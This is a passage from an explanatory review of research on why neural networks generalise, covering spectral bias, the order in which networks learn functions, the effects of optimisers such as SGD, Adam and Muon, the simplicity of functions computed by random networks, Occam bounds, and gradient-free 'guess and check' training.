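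The slow wave keeps the same sign for half the range, so its errors add up. The fast wave changes sign every twentieth of the range, so most of its errors cancel. If the unit is on from b to 2π, the total for a wave sin(kx) is (cos(kb) − 1)/k, which is at most 2/k in size. The largest possible push is therefore a tenth as large for the fast wave (k = 10) as for the slow wave (k = 1). A given shift of the threshold also changes the fast wave in the output by only about a tenth as much. Together, these two effects make the network learn the fast wave roughly 100 times more slowly.

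This agrees with *The Convergence Rate of Neural Networks for Learned Functions of Different Frequencies* (2019), a theoretical study of very wide two-layer networks. It found that the time to learn a wave of frequency k grows as k². In these networks, the error in each wave shrinks exponentially. When the slow wave's error is down to 1%, the fast wave still has about 95% of its error, and the output looks much like sin(x) alone. *Theory of the Frequency Principle for General Deep Neural Networks* (2019) extends the analysis to deeper networks and links the effect to the smoothness of the functions that a network's units compute.

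Rahaman and colleagues tested the idea with a six-layer network and a sum of ten waves, with 5 to 50 cycles over the range of inputs. The network fitted the slow waves first, even when the fastest had ten times the amplitude of the slowest. This order may also arise because fast waves require large weights, which take time to grow, and the weights did grow as the network fitted the faster waves. When the researchers made small random changes to the trained weights, the network's fit to the fast waves worsened most, which suggests that the weight settings that produce these waves fill only a small volume of the space of possible settings.

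For images, "frequency" refers to how quickly the network's output changes as the image changes, not to fine detail in the image. Computing all the frequencies of a function of 784 pixels is infeasible, so Xu and colleagues smoothed the labels by replacing each one with an average over similar training images. They treated the smoothed labels as the low-frequency part and the remainder as the high-frequency part, and split the network's outputs in the same way. On MNIST and CIFAR-10, the error fell much faster in the low-frequency part than in the high-frequency part, including in VGG16, a standard large image network.

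This order comes from the learning method rather than the problem. Xu and colleagues also solved Poisson's equation, a standard equation from physics, with both a network and the Jacobi method, a conventional technique that improves an approximate solution step by step. The network got the slow components right before the fast ones, while the Jacobi method did the reverse.

Spectral bias could explain the early peak in accuracy that Arpit and colleagues had seen, because random labels contain a lot of high-frequency noise. Rahaman and colleagues added waves to the labels of two MNIST digits. Low-frequency waves worsened the network's best performance on held-back digits, but high-frequency waves hardly affected it, because the network learned to tell the digits apart before it fitted the noise. The bias can also be a disadvantage. Xu and colleagues give the example of parity, the function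 with the highest frequency, on which networks are known to generalise badly.

However, what counts as a low frequency depends on the shape of the data. Rahaman and colleagues placed their training points along a flower-shaped curve in a plane and trained a network to learn a wave along it. The more petals the flower had, the more easily the network learned high-frequency waves. On a curve that winds back and forth, a function can alternate quickly along the curve and still vary slowly across the plane. So a labelling that looks complicated along the data may be simple for the network, and the shape of real image data is largely unknown.

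### Linear classifiers and simple statistics

Another way to test the order in which networks learn is to measure how much of a network's early success a simpler model can explain. Nakkiran, Kaplun and colleagues (2019) did this with linear classifiers in *SGD on Neural Networks Learns Functions of Increasing Complexity*. Comparing accuracies isn't enough, because two classifiers can both be right 80% of the time on quite different examples.

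They measured success by mutual information, the number of bits that a classifier's answer gives about the true label. For two equally common classes, a perfect classifier gives 1 bit, and one that is right 80% of the time in each class gives about 0.28. Call the network's answer F, the linear classifier's answer L and the true label Y. The part of the network's success that the linear classifier explains is

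I(F; Y) − I(F; Y | L),

where the second term is the information that F still adds once L is known. If both classifiers are right 80% of the time and always agree, F adds nothing, and L explains all of the 0.28 bits. If their mistakes are unrelated, F adds about 0.18 bits, and L explains only about a third of the network's success.

The researchers trained networks with plain SGD on four two-class tasks, such as telling animals from objects in CIFAR-10. In every task, a linear classifier explained most of the network's performance until the network matched the classifier's performance. When the task was to separate the first five CIFAR-10 classes from the last five, the linear classifier explained 80% of the network's performance at that point. A made-up classifier with the same accuracy but random mistakes explained 31%, close to the figure expected if its mistakes were unrelated to the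 network's.

Nakkiran and colleagues say that a linear classifier explains "almost all" of the early improvement, which slightly overstates the result for a task where a fifth is unexplained. Several linear classifiers did equally well on that task, and the researchers chose the one that agreed best with the network, which favours a high score. Still, there might have been no linear classifier that agreed so well. The agreement covers only predictions on the data, so the network's class boundary may be far from straight between data points.

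Refinetti, Ingrosso and Goldt (2023), in *Neural networks trained with SGD learn distributions of increasing complexity*, focused on the data a network learns from rather than the function it learns. A network might first use only the average image in each class, then the covariance (how pixels vary together), and later the higher-order statistics, which involve three or more pixels at once and are needed to describe features such as sharp edges and shapes.

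They began with a case they could solve mathematically, in which a single unit has to separate two rectangular clouds of points. The unit first lined up with the difference between the clouds' averages, then corrected for the covariance within each cloud, and finally for higher-order statistics. Its boundary stayed a straight line throughout, even as the information it used about the data became more complex.

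For deep networks, they made three simplified copies of the CIFAR-10 training set. One contained random images that matched the real ones only in the average and covariance of each class, and looked like coloured blurs. The other two contained images from generative models, which imitate real pictures more closely. They then trained the same 18-layer network on each copy and on the real pictures, always from the same starting weights, and tested it on real pictures.

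| Training images | What they preserve | Steps for which accuracy matches training on real pictures |
|---|---|---|
| Random images from Gaussian distributions | Average and covariance of each class | About 50 |
| Images from a set of small generative networks | Some higher-order statistics as well | About 1,000 |
| Images from a large diffusion model | More of the higher-order statistics | About 2,000 |

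For the first 50 steps, then, training on real objects instead of blurs did not improve the network's accuracy. Two equally accurate networks can still make different predictions, but the order of learning fits the hypothesis well. Refinetti and colleagues found the same order in several other image networks, including some already trained on ImageNet.

### The order of learning in language models

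A language model learns to predict the next token in a text, which may be a whole word or part of one. The natural counterpart to low-order statistics is the n-gram, a run of n successive tokens. With n = 1, the statistics record only how common each token is, and with n = 2 they record which token tends to follow which.

*Neural Networks Learn Statistics of Increasing Complexity* (2024) tested Pythia, a family of language models of different sizes, on artificial text generated from n-gram statistics alone. The models learned low-order statistics early. Their predictions on text generated from those statistics then got worse for a time, which the paper likens to forgetting. The models may instead have learned some grammar, which would make them worse at predicting text without any. Later in training their predictions improved again, perhaps because they had learned to infer a passage's statistics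 from its opening tokens.

*Language Model Behavioral Phases are Consistent Across Architecture, Training Data, and Scale* (2025) reports that language models' predictions track longer and longer n-grams during training, regardless of architecture, data or size. *The Grammar-Learning Trajectories of Neural Language Models* (2021) also reports a consistent pattern, with different models learning grammatical phenomena in nearly the same order. That order need not run from simple to complex, however, and the study leaves open which measure of linguistic complexity would best match it.

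A model can track short n-grams without starting by storing short strings. In *Developmental approach reveals the statistical learning of Neural Language Models* (2026), researchers trained models on an artificial grammar whose words fell into broad categories with narrower ones inside them. Early on, the models treated each broad category as uniform and predicted sequences never seen in training. They learned the narrower restrictions only later, so they over-generalised first rather than building broad categories by merging narrow ones. The result held for six versions of the grammar with the categories in different orders.

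### SGD, Adam and Muon

Most of the image experiments used SGD, but few large models are trained with it today. The usual choice is Adam, which divides each weight's average gradient by a measure of the gradient's typical size, so all weights move by roughly similar amounts. If the gradient is 0.9 for one weight and 0.1 for another, SGD moves the first nine times as far as the second, while a version of Adam without the averaging moves both equally.

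*The Rich and the Simple* (Vasudeva, Lee and colleagues, 2025) compared full-batch gradient descent with Adam on points in a plane. One class formed a single cluster on the left, and the other formed two clusters on the right, one above the other. A vertical line separates the classes fairly well, but the best boundary bends around the single cluster. With gradient descent, a network of 100 hidden units learned a straight boundary that depended only on horizontal position. With Adam, it used both coordinates and learned a bent boundary close to the best one.

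Vasudeva and colleagues proved a version of this result for unlimited data, a simplified error measure and Adam without averaging. The proof describes the direction of the weights after unlimited training, so in this setting gradient descent's preference for a linear function is permanent and makes the network less accurate. Adam also did better than SGD on six datasets with shortcut features, which predict the label in training but not reliably elsewhere. The researchers do not conclude that Adam is always preferable, and they note that simplicity bias can help on new data from the same source.

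Muon, a newer optimiser that DeepSeek used to train its V4 model, goes further in equalising updates. It treats the weights between two layers as a matrix and splits each update into independent directions. These normally differ in strength, but Muon gives them all roughly the same strength. In *To Use or not to Use Muon*, Dragutinović, Zhang and Ranganath (2026) argue that this removes the step-by-step order of learning and the delays it causes.

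The theory is clearest for linear networks. Starting from small weights, gradient descent learns the patterns in the data one at a time, and a pattern of strength s takes a time proportional to 1/s. A simplified form of Muon learns all the patterns at the same pace, and each takes a time proportional to √s. If one pattern is four times as strong as another, gradient descent learns the stronger one in a quarter of the time it needs for the weaker one, while simplified Muon takes twice as long.

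In one of their experiments, each MNIST digit also had a bright pixel whose position indicated the class. Reading the pixel is simpler than recognising a handwritten digit by almost any measure. Yet SGD relied on the digit alone for much of training, while Muon started to use the pixel earlier. SGD did worse than Muon at recognising digits without the pixel only when the researchers made the pixel brighter. The order in which SGD learns features therefore seems to depend on their strength in the data, which often coincides with simplicity but not always.

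Dragutinović and colleagues also looked for cases where learning everything at once is harmful. One network had to convert four numbers, written in any of seven input codes, into four vectors that were the same at each of seven outputs. It saw only 14 of the 49 pairings of input code and output in training. With SGD, it learned the common rule and got the unseen pairings right, but with simplified Muon it fitted the training pairings perfectly and failed on the others. In another test, small transformers (the design behind most language models) learned to count around a cycle of eight numbers in steps of 1, 2, 3, −1 and −3. Those trained with SGD handled the unseen step of −2 nearly as well as the familiar step of 2, while those trained with Muon handled it poorly.

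All these tasks are tiny, and the researchers chose them to expose a weakness. They acknowledge that nobody yet knows how to train large models stably with SGD, so the comparison can't simply be repeated at full scale. The results also depend on more than the choice of optimiser. Das and colleagues found that, at a low learning rate, SGD's results depended heavily on the scale of the starting weights, while test accuracy under Adam or Muon varied by only about 4 percentage points. But with a better-tuned recipe, SGD's results no longer depended on that scale either.

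The order in which networks learn frequencies seems to depend less on the optimiser. Rahaman and colleagues used Adam to train networks on sums of waves, and the networks still learned the slow waves first. *On understanding and overcoming spectral biases of deep neural network learning methods* (2025) notes the same order for quasi-Newton methods, which adjust their steps using estimates of curvature. Adam can therefore weaken a preference for linear boundaries without removing the preference for slow waves, so a claim that an optimiser "loses simplicity bias" is ambiguous unless the bias is named.

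### From the order of learning to the final function

A network that learns simple functions first can still end with a complex one. *The Convergence Rate of Neural Networks for Learned Functions of Different Frequencies* argues that if some low-frequency function fits the data, the network will reach it before any complicated alternative. That may well be right when such a function exists and training stops there, but networks that interpolate noisy data have to continue until they have fitted the exceptions too. With random labels, an extreme case, the critical sample ratio of Arpit and colleagues also rose gradually, and the final functions were complex.

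Fridovich-Keil, Gontijo-Lopes and Roelofs (2021), in *Spectral Bias in Practice*, confirmed that modern image networks have a spectral bias on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. They also found that training changes that improved accuracy on new CIFAR-10 images tended to produce functions with higher frequencies overall but lower frequencies near examples of each class. Whether such a function counts as simpler therefore depends on where one measures its frequencies.

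The order of learning might also help generalisation without making the final function simple. In Nakkiran and colleagues' experiments, the linear classifier still explained about as much of the network's success after the network had fitted every training example. They illustrate this with points in a disc, divided by a wavy line, with 10% of the labels wrong. The network's boundary is nearly straight at first, then follows the wave, and finally bends around the wrong labels while keeping the wave elsewhere. The final boundary is complicated, but most new points still fall on the correct side of it.

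Arpit and colleagues wrote that it was unclear why networks able to fit noise find solutions that generalise on real data. None of these experiments compared the final function with the other functions that fit the same labels, which would be necessary to show that it is unusually simple.

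## The functions that random networks compute (from 2018)

Researchers can make that comparison without training a network. A network with random weights already computes some function, and drawing the weights many times shows how often each function appears. Valle Pérez and colleagues did this in 2018. They call the mapping from weights to functions the parameter-function map. Many settings of the weights produce the same function, and the probability P(f) that random weights produce a function f is in effect f's share of the weight space.

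A single unit with two input bits shows how uneven these shares can be. Suppose the unit outputs 1 when w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ is above zero, and both weights come from the same bell curve centred on zero. A quarter of the time both weights are negative, and the output is always 0. In another quarter both are positive, and the unit computes "x₁ or x₂". When the signs differ, the function depends on which weight is positive and which is larger in magnitude, giving four more functions with a probability of one-eighth each. The other ten functions of two bits never appear.

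### Ten billion random networks

The network in the main experiment took seven input bits, had two hidden layers of 40 rectified linear units, and gave one output bit. It had 2,001 parameters, and the researchers checked that it could express almost all of the 2^128 possible functions. If all the functions were equally likely, each would have a probability of about 3 × 10^−39, and ten billion randomly sampled networks would almost certainly all compute different functions.

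In the actual sample of ten billion, some functions appeared repeatedly. When the functions are ranked from most to least common, their frequencies closely follow Zipf's law, here in the form P = 1/(r ln 2^128), where r is the rank. This formula gives the most common function a probability of about 1.1% and the thousandth about 0.001%. It fits well even though it has no adjustable parameters. If it holds for all 2^128 functions, their probabilities span about 39 orders of magnitude. But ten billion draws are too few to measure probabilities far below 10^−10, so most of that range is extrapolation.

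The researchers plotted frequency against the Lempel-Ziv score for a sample of 100 million networks. They left out functions that appeared only once, because a single appearance is weak evidence of how rare a function is. Every function with a high probability had a low score. Drawing the weights from a different distribution made very little difference. Adding hidden layers beyond the second shifted the distribution of functions towards even simpler ones.

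Part of this result has a general explanation, which Valle Pérez and colleagues took from the theory of description length. Imagine a list of all the functions in order of probability. A function with a probability of one in a million must be among the first million, because the probabilities add up to 1, so 20 bits are enough to give its position. Anyone who knows the network's design and how the weights are drawn could rebuild the list and look the function up. Its description length is therefore at most log₂(1/P(f)) bits, plus the fixed cost of describing the network. The version that the researchers use is

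P(f) ≤ 2^(−aK(f) + b),

where K(f) is the estimated description length and the constants a and b depend on the network and the measure, but not on f.

The argument rules out functions that are both common and complicated, but a simple function may still be rare. It also doesn't show that the map is biased, since it holds even for a map that makes every function equally unlikely. The fixed number of bits needed to describe the network is negligible only for long tables. It could easily exceed the 128 bits in a seven-bit function's table, so the evidence of bias for these functions comes from the sampling.

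### How far an input must change

In *Random deep neural networks are biased towards simple functions*, De Palma, Kiani and Lloyd (2018) studied how sensitive very wide networks of rectified linear units with random weights are to changes in their input. They proved that, for an n-bit input, the nearest input with a different output is on average at least √(n/(2π ln n)) bit flips away. If the bits to flip are chosen at random, the number needed to change the output grows in proportion to n, and in simulations it was about n/3. For a function picked uniformly from all possible functions of a long input, the two figures are one flip and two flips.

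An MNIST digit in pure black and white has 784 pixels. A random network's classification of the digit changes after about 4.3 pixel flips if the pixels are well chosen, or about 260 if they are chosen at random.

A rough version of the argument explains both formulas. Suppose the network's output, before it becomes a 0 or a 1, is scaled so that its typical size is 1. Flipping one bit leaves the other n − 1 unchanged, so the output moves up or down by only about 2/√n. Random flips add up like the steps of a random walk, so h of them move the output by about 2√(h/n), which reaches 1 when h = n/4. Picking the best bit each time takes far fewer flips, because the largest of n random changes is about √(2 ln n) times the typical one. About √(n/(8 ln n)) flips are then enough to move the output by 1. For 784 pixels that is 3.8, close to the 4.3 from the full proof.

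De Palma and colleagues checked the formula on 1,000 random networks for each input size, and it was accurate to within 1.5% for inputs of about 100 bits or more. For seven bits, it gives a distance of 0.76 flips, but the smallest possible distance is one flip, so the formula adds nothing to the seven-bit experiment of Valle Pérez and colleagues.

The result helps to explain which simple functions are common. Random networks seem to favour functions with low sensitivity, and because these have short descriptions, the networks' truth tables compress well. A short description does not imply low sensitivity, however. Parity has a short description but high sensitivity, and its probability under random weights is exponentially small in n.

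These theorems concern untrained networks, and training can undo the property. A network trained to copy the last bit of its input changes its answer when that bit is flipped. De Palma and colleagues trained 400 networks to tell odd digits from even ones, with an average test accuracy of 98.8%. For random patterns of black and white pixels, the nearest input with a different answer was about 4.3 flips away, as in an untrained network. It was further away for real digits. In a set of 20 networks, the average distance was 10.5 flips for test digits that the networks classified correctly and 2.3 for those they got wrong.

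### From a prior to a guarantee

The Occam bound turns the probability of a function into a limit on its error. Fix a probability P(f) for every function before seeing the data (a prior). With probability at least 1 − δ, any function that fits all n randomly drawn examples has a true error of at most

(ln(1/P(f)) + ln(1/δ))/n.

The proof starts from the probability that a function f with true error ε fits n random examples, which is (1 − ε)^n and therefore at most e^(−εn). If ε is larger than the bound for f, this probability is less than δP(f). Since the probabilities P(f) add up to 1, the chance that any function fits the data but has an error above its bound is less than δ.

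With 64 examples and δ = 0.05, the bound for a function with a prior probability of 10^−6 is (13.8 + 3.0)/64, or 26%. A uniform prior over all 2^128 functions gives the capacity bound for the full class, (88.7 + 3.0)/64, or 143%, which is useless. As with Wilson's description-length bound, the result depends on the function that training finds, not on the size of the class.

The proof does not depend on simplicity, so the bound is just as valid for a prior that favours complicated functions. But such a prior would rarely give much probability to a function that fits real data. The simplicity of random networks helps only if the problems people want to solve mostly have simple solutions. Valle Pérez and colleagues think there are many reasons to believe this, though their experiments did not test it.

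For images, they used a related bound that replaces P(f) with the marginal likelihood, which is the total prior probability of all functions that fit the training labels. Wilson and Izmailov also used this quantity to tell real labels from random ones. The bound applies to the average error of a learner that picks among the fitting functions in proportion to P(f). The table gives the results for 10,000 training images, with the ten classes of each dataset merged into two. One of the datasets, Fashion-MNIST, contains small pictures of clothes.

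| Dataset | Convolutional network, test error | Bound | Fully connected network, test error | Bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 2.3% | 13.4% | 3.1% | 16.9% |
| Fashion-MNIST | 7.1% | 17.5% | 7.0% | 18.8% |
| CIFAR-10 | 32.0% | 48.5% | 34.1% | 51.8% |

The bounds are well above the other two for CIFAR-10, as they should be, and they rose when the researchers randomised some of the labels. On CIFAR-10, however, they range from slightly below to slightly above the 50% error of guessing. They also depend on the assumed scale of the random weights. The researchers measured the variance of the weights in networks trained with SGD and found it was about a tenth of what they had assumed. With the measured value, the bounds were above 50% even for correct labels. The researchers note that the measured variance need not be the right one for the prior, but that means the scale still has to be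 chosen.

### SGD compared with random sampling

The bound for images also assumes that SGD picks among the fitting functions roughly as random sampling would. Mingard, Valle-Pérez and colleagues tested this on networks of a more realistic size in *Is SGD a Bayesian sampler?* (2020). Their main example was a network with two hidden layers of 1,024 units, trained on 10,000 MNIST pictures to tell odd digits from even ones. To make the functions countable, they treated two networks as computing the same function if both gave the same labels to the same 100 test pictures. That leaves 2^100, or about 10^30, functions that fit the training data.

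They trained a million networks with SGD from different random starting weights, stopped each one when it first fitted all the training labels, and counted how often each function appeared.

They could not estimate the other probability by drawing random weights and keeping the networks that fit. For a similar task and a network with one hidden layer, the bound in the table above implies that random weights would fit 10,000 digits roughly once in 10^800 draws. So the researchers approximated the network with a Gaussian process, which a random network's outputs resemble more closely as its layers get wider. When the labels are treated as numbers, the distribution of a Gaussian process given the training data has an exact formula. The researchers drew a million functions from this distribution.

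The two samples shared 913 functions, which accounted for 97.70% of the SGD runs and 99.96% of the Gaussian-process draws. A few tens of functions made up 90% of each sample. The probabilities of these functions under the two methods usually agreed to within a factor of ten, which is close when the average function has a probability of 10^−30. The average test error was 1.88% with SGD and 1.61% with the Gaussian process, which stands in for random sampling.

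Methods with similar average errors do not always agree this closely. The researchers also tried the neural tangent kernel, which approximates gradient descent with tiny steps in an infinitely wide network. Its average error was 1.69%, but the functions it found accounted for only 65.8% of the SGD runs. It put too much weight on one function with two errors.

Mingard and colleagues found broadly similar agreement between optimisers and random sampling when they tested Adam and other relatives of SGD, convolutional networks on pictures of clothes, and a network that classified film reviews. They concluded that the main bias is present before training and that the choice of optimiser and its settings has a secondary effect.

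Several approximations stand behind this conclusion:

- A Gaussian process matches a random network exactly only if the layers are infinitely wide. Valle Pérez and colleagues had found close agreement for layers of 784 units, but they compared the labels of just ten images.
- In the main comparison, the labels were the numbers +1 and −1. The Gaussian process was fitted to these targets, which is a stricter condition than putting each picture on the right side of zero.
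- Most classifiers train with a different error measure, cross-entropy, for which there is no exact formula. The researchers then needed a further approximation, and the agreement was looser.
- Functions with many errors never appeared in the SGD runs. That SGD avoids them as strongly as random sampling does is a conjecture.

The scale of the weights also matters. In an earlier test with seven-bit functions, Valle Pérez and colleagues compared a variant of SGD with a Gaussian process. Their probabilities agreed closely when the assumed weight scale was 10, but much less well when it was 1. Later experiments avoided the Gaussian process by drawing actual networks until one fitted the data, a method called guess and check.

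### Weakening the bias

Even perfect agreement would not show that the bias towards simple functions makes networks generalise. Mingard and colleagues (2025) describe this as the weakness of the earlier work, including their own. Nobody had been able to change the bias much, so some other property of the networks might have been responsible.

Researchers found that they could change the bias towards simple functions in networks of tanh units, which have an S-shaped response that levels off at −1 and +1. When the weights are small, two slightly different inputs become more alike as they pass through the layers, which physicists call the ordered regime. In the chaotic regime, the weights are large, most units sit near one of their extremes, and small differences grow from layer to layer until similar inputs give unrelated outputs. Raising the scale of the random weights therefore makes the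 functions more complicated without changing the network's design.

Mingard and colleagues used ten-layer networks with 40 units per layer on the seven-bit functions, with weight scales from 1 to 8, and drew 100 million sets of weights. At scale 1, the bias was much like that of networks with rectified linear units. At scale 8 it was weaker, but they estimated that the simplest functions were still about 10^25 times as likely as the average function.

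Even a strong bias towards simple functions doesn't guarantee that a random network will compute one, because the number of functions doubles with each extra bit of description length. If the probability of each function halves with every extra bit, the two effects cancel, and a random network is about equally likely to have any level of complexity. If the probability falls by a factor of only 2^0.8 per bit, a function that needs 100 more bits is 2^80 times less likely, but there are 2^100 times as many such functions. As a group, they are about a million times more likely than the simpler ones. In the experiment, the distribution over complexity was nearly flat at scale 1, while at scale 8 it was heavily concentrated on complicated functions.

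The researchers then trained networks on 64 rows of the table, from 1,000 random starts at each scale. On simple targets, the scale-8 networks generalised significantly worse, although they fitted the training rows equally well. They typically learned functions more complicated than the target, whereas the scale-1 networks usually learned simpler ones. The difference shrank as the targets became more complicated, and neither kind did well on the most complicated ones. In the 2023 preprint, Mingard and colleagues remark that the weaker bias might still qualify as an Occam's razor. Good generalisation therefore depends on how strongly a network prefers simple functions, not just on whether it prefers them.

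A further experiment connects this to the older idea of limiting capacity. The researchers discarded every solution above a chosen complexity and gradually raised the limit. For a learner that picks at random among the functions that fit, the error grew steadily as more complicated functions became available. For the scale-1 networks, the error hardly changed once the limit was above the target's complexity, because these networks rarely learned the more complicated functions.

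The same pattern appeared with images. Tanh networks trained to fit every picture in a set of 1,000 from MNIST or 5,000 from CIFAR-10 made more errors on new pictures as the weight scale or the number of layers increased. On MNIST, random networks with a larger weight scale also had a higher critical sample ratio, the measure that Arpit and colleagues had used. When the researchers corrupted 25% or 50% of the MNIST training labels, the advantage of the more strongly biased networks shrank.

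This is the closest thing to a causal test, because the researchers deliberately changed the bias and generalisation changed with it. But the weight scale also determines where SGD starts, and a network that starts from a complicated function may keep much of it, particularly if training moves the weights only a little. This effect may partly explain Mingard and colleagues' image results. They trained those networks at a low learning rate, where Das and colleagues had found a strong dependence on the starting scale, and stopped as soon as the networks fitted the data.

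A calculation by Mingard and colleagues partly answers this objection for seven-bit functions. They used random networks alone to predict the complexity of the functions that training would find. For each level of complexity, they multiplied the share of random networks at that level by the average chance that the five most accurate functions they had found there would each fit 64 randomly drawn rows. A function that is wrong on a tenth of all rows, for example, has a chance of about 0.9^64, or 0.1%. The predictions matched the main trends in the training results, at both weight scales and for targets of different complexity. Because the calculation did not involve SGD, this makes it less likely that the difference between the scales is only a side effect of how SGD moves from its starting point. However, the prediction covers levels of complexity, not individual functions.

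### Small inputs and the choice of measure

Researchers can count how often random networks compute each complete function only when the inputs are very small. For images, they had to reduce a function to its labels on 100 or 1,000 images and use other measures of complexity. Valle Pérez and colleagues took 250 random settings of a four-layer convolutional network and recorded how each labelled 1,000 CIFAR-10 images. Labellings with a lower critical sample ratio, a measure of complexity, had higher estimated probabilities. This agrees with the Boolean results, but 250 labellings are a tiny sample, and the probabilities were again estimated with a Gaussian process. Researchers have since sampled random transformers.

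The bias also depends on the type of unit. With rectified linear units, unlike tanh units, it barely changes with the weight scale. De Palma and colleagues had anticipated this difference, because for units other than rectified linear ones, the distance they guarantee from an input to the nearest input with a different answer can shrink exponentially with the number of layers. Neural networks therefore have a strong bias towards simple functions only with certain designs and starting weight scales, including common ones.

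The Lempel-Ziv score is also just one choice of complexity measure, and it might only reflect how unevenly a table is split between zeros and ones. To test this, Valle Pérez and colleagues trained networks on target functions with exactly as many ones as zeros. The error still rose with the score, so the networks' preference was not only for uneven tables.

A harder problem is that the target functions in the learning experiments came from random networks. Some had the highest possible Lempel-Ziv complexity score, yet trained networks still predicted them better than chance. On truly random functions, the networks did no better than the unbiased learner, and sometimes worse. Valle Pérez and colleagues suggest that networks are biased towards functions that are simple in a stronger sense than the Lempel-Ziv score measures. That may be right, but the match could also be a product of the design,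 because the targets came from the same kind of network that then learned them. If "simple" came to mean whatever networks learn easily, simplicity bias would be true by definition, so independent measures such as sensitivity are needed.

Mingard and colleagues aim to explain only why large networks generalise at all, not why one network does better than another. They expect other biases, including some from SGD, to matter for the second question. One candidate is feature learning, in which training changes the internal signals a network uses to represent its inputs. The standard Gaussian-process calculations leave it out, and the researchers think it is probably important for neural networks' success on large datasets.

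## Whether gradient descent is needed (from 2019, with the 2022 gradient-free experiments)

Mingard and colleagues concluded in 2020 that the choice of optimiser has a secondary effect, but they compared SGD with a Gaussian process, which only approximates random networks. Other researchers tested the idea more directly by using gradient-free methods to find networks that fit the training data.

The test is only interesting if some weight settings fit the training pictures but classify new ones badly. Otherwise, any method that fits the training pictures would do. Huang, Emam and colleagues (2019), in *Understanding Generalization through Visualizations*, showed that such settings exist by deliberately training networks to reach them. They "poisoned" the training by mixing extra pictures from the same source into each batch, then lowering the error on the ordinary pictures while raising it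 on the extra ones. A large enough network could do both.

For one experiment, the researchers used SVHN, a set of house-number photographs, because it comes with 531,000 spare pictures. They trained an 18-layer network normally and a poisoned copy with the same starting weights and settings. Both classified every training picture correctly. On the test pictures, the normal network got 97.1% right and the poisoned one got 28.2%.

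Bad solutions can also lie close to the path SGD takes. In a toy problem with points arranged in a spiral, the researchers saved the weights after every ten passes of normal training, started poisoned training from each saved copy, and found a bad solution nearby every time. They judged closeness on a two-dimensional map of the weights, which distorts distances, so "nearby" is approximate.

Other training methods also avoid the bad solutions. Huang and colleagues trained a standard image network with 13 methods, two of which did not use gradients. All 13 trained networks generalised far better than a linear model of pixel values and their products, which fitted all of CIFAR-10's training pictures but got 49% of the test pictures right. They concluded that good generalisation comes largely from the shape of the loss, the error measure that training reduces, and less from the choice of optimiser.

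### Wide and narrow basins

A solution is flat if small changes to the weights leave the loss low, and sharp if they raise it a lot. The region of low loss around a solution is its basin. In the poisoned networks, the boundary between classes ran very close to many training points, so a small change in the weights put some of those points on the wrong side. These solutions were therefore sharp, with narrow basins.

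When a network has many weights, a small difference in a basin's width becomes an enormous difference in its volume. Fan, Sandlund and Ko (2025) point out in *Sharp Minima Can Generalize* that a basin twice as wide along each of N weights has 2^N times the volume. The network that Huang and colleagues trained on CIFAR-10 had 269,722 weights, so a basin only 10% wider along each weight would have more than 10^11,000 times the volume.

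Huang and colleagues estimated the volumes of basins on SVHN by moving away from each solution in 3,000 random directions, recording the distance r at which the loss crossed a threshold, and averaging r^N, where N is the number of parameters. By this estimate, the basins of good solutions were at least 10^10,000 times as large as those of bad ones. If so, a search that landed in a basin by chance would practically never land in a bad one.

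The estimate is rough, because the average of r^N depends almost entirely on the few directions in which the basin is widest, and 3,000 samples would probably miss them. More seriously, the comparison leaves out the number of basins of each kind. There are about 10^26,000 ways to label SVHN's roughly 26,000 test pictures, and nearly all are bad. In principle, the bad solutions could fill more of the weight space in total, even if each had a far smaller basin.

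Huang and colleagues also designed a problem on which the bias should fail, with red and blue points on rings that a circle could separate. The networks found the circle when the gap between the innermost rings was wide, but when it was very narrow they learned ragged boundaries that picked out individual red points and kept well away from the more numerous blue ones. The circle has the same short description in both cases, so the bias in these networks was towards a wide margin rather than a short description.

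### Guess and check

Sampling the weights at random avoids the problem of counting basins, because it accounts for both their number and their size. Chiang, Ni and colleagues (2022), in *Loss Landscapes are All You Need*, called their version guess and check. It draws every weight at random between −1 and 1, and redraws them all until the network classifies every training example correctly. Each guess is independent of the others, so any bias in the result must come from the architecture and the distribution of the weights.

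The volume hypothesis is that networks generalise because solutions that generalise well fill most of the weight space that fits the training data. SGD would then probably find one even without a bias towards good solutions.

Chiang and colleagues' main experiments used LeNet, a small convolutional network with more than 10,000 weights. The task was to tell apart two classes of MNIST or CIFAR-10 images after training on between 2 and 32 examples. The network could fit the training examples and still misclassify 10,000 test examples, so bad solutions existed. Yet guess and check performed much like SGD and better than linear models, and it seemed to do better with wider networks.

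The researchers compared SGD with guess and check within narrow bands of normalised loss, which they calculated after rescaling each layer's weights to a standard size. They rescaled the weights because, in a network of rectified linear units that already classifies every example correctly, multiplying all the weights by ten lowers the loss without changing any classification. Without the bands, as Chiang acknowledged in slides, SGD would do "much much better", because guess and check mostly finds networks with a higher loss.

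Comparing networks within a loss band tests whether SGD has any advantage beyond reaching a lower loss. But SGD may find better solutions by reaching a lower loss. In these experiments, networks with a lower loss predicted better, even though all of them fitted every training example.

### The cost of guessing

The datasets had to be tiny because the number of guesses needed grows exponentially with the number of examples. A random labelling matches n two-class examples with probability 2^−n, which is 1 in 65,536 for n = 16 and about 1 in 4.3 billion for n = 32. With ten classes, 16 examples would take 10^16 guesses on average. Random networks can match real data more often than random labellings do, since they are biased towards some labellings, but not often enough to make large datasets practical. For 10,000 two-class digits, the earlier estimate was one success in about 10^800 draws,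 compared with one in about 10^3,010 for random labellings.

Theory suggests that the result will generalise when guess and check succeeds sooner than expected by chance. In *How Uniform Random Weights Induce Non-uniform Bias*, Buzaglo, Harel and colleagues (2024) consider the probability p that a random network computes the same function as the "teacher" network that produced the labels. On average, guess and check needs at most 1/p guesses, because it stops at the teacher's function if nothing else has fitted first. It therefore chooses, in effect, from about 1/p functions, and the number of examples it needs to generalise grows with ln(1/p), much as in the Occam bound.

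If p is one in a million, roughly 170 examples are enough for an error below 10% with 95% confidence. Fitting 170 random labels would take about 10^51 guesses, while fitting the teacher's labels takes at most a million on average. Buzaglo and colleagues also showed that, with enough examples, bad solutions probably make up only a small share of the volume that fits the data. This proves the volume hypothesis for targets that random networks produce often enough, but it doesn't establish that real image labels are such targets.

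To use more data, Chiang and colleagues tried two other gradient-free methods. Pattern search changes one weight at a time, and random greedy search tries small random changes to the best solution so far. The slides from their conference talk, *Loss Landscapes are all you need* (2023), list experiments with ten classes and 100 to 1,000 training examples, and others with five examples per class on a larger network. The researchers reported test accuracy comparable to SGD's.

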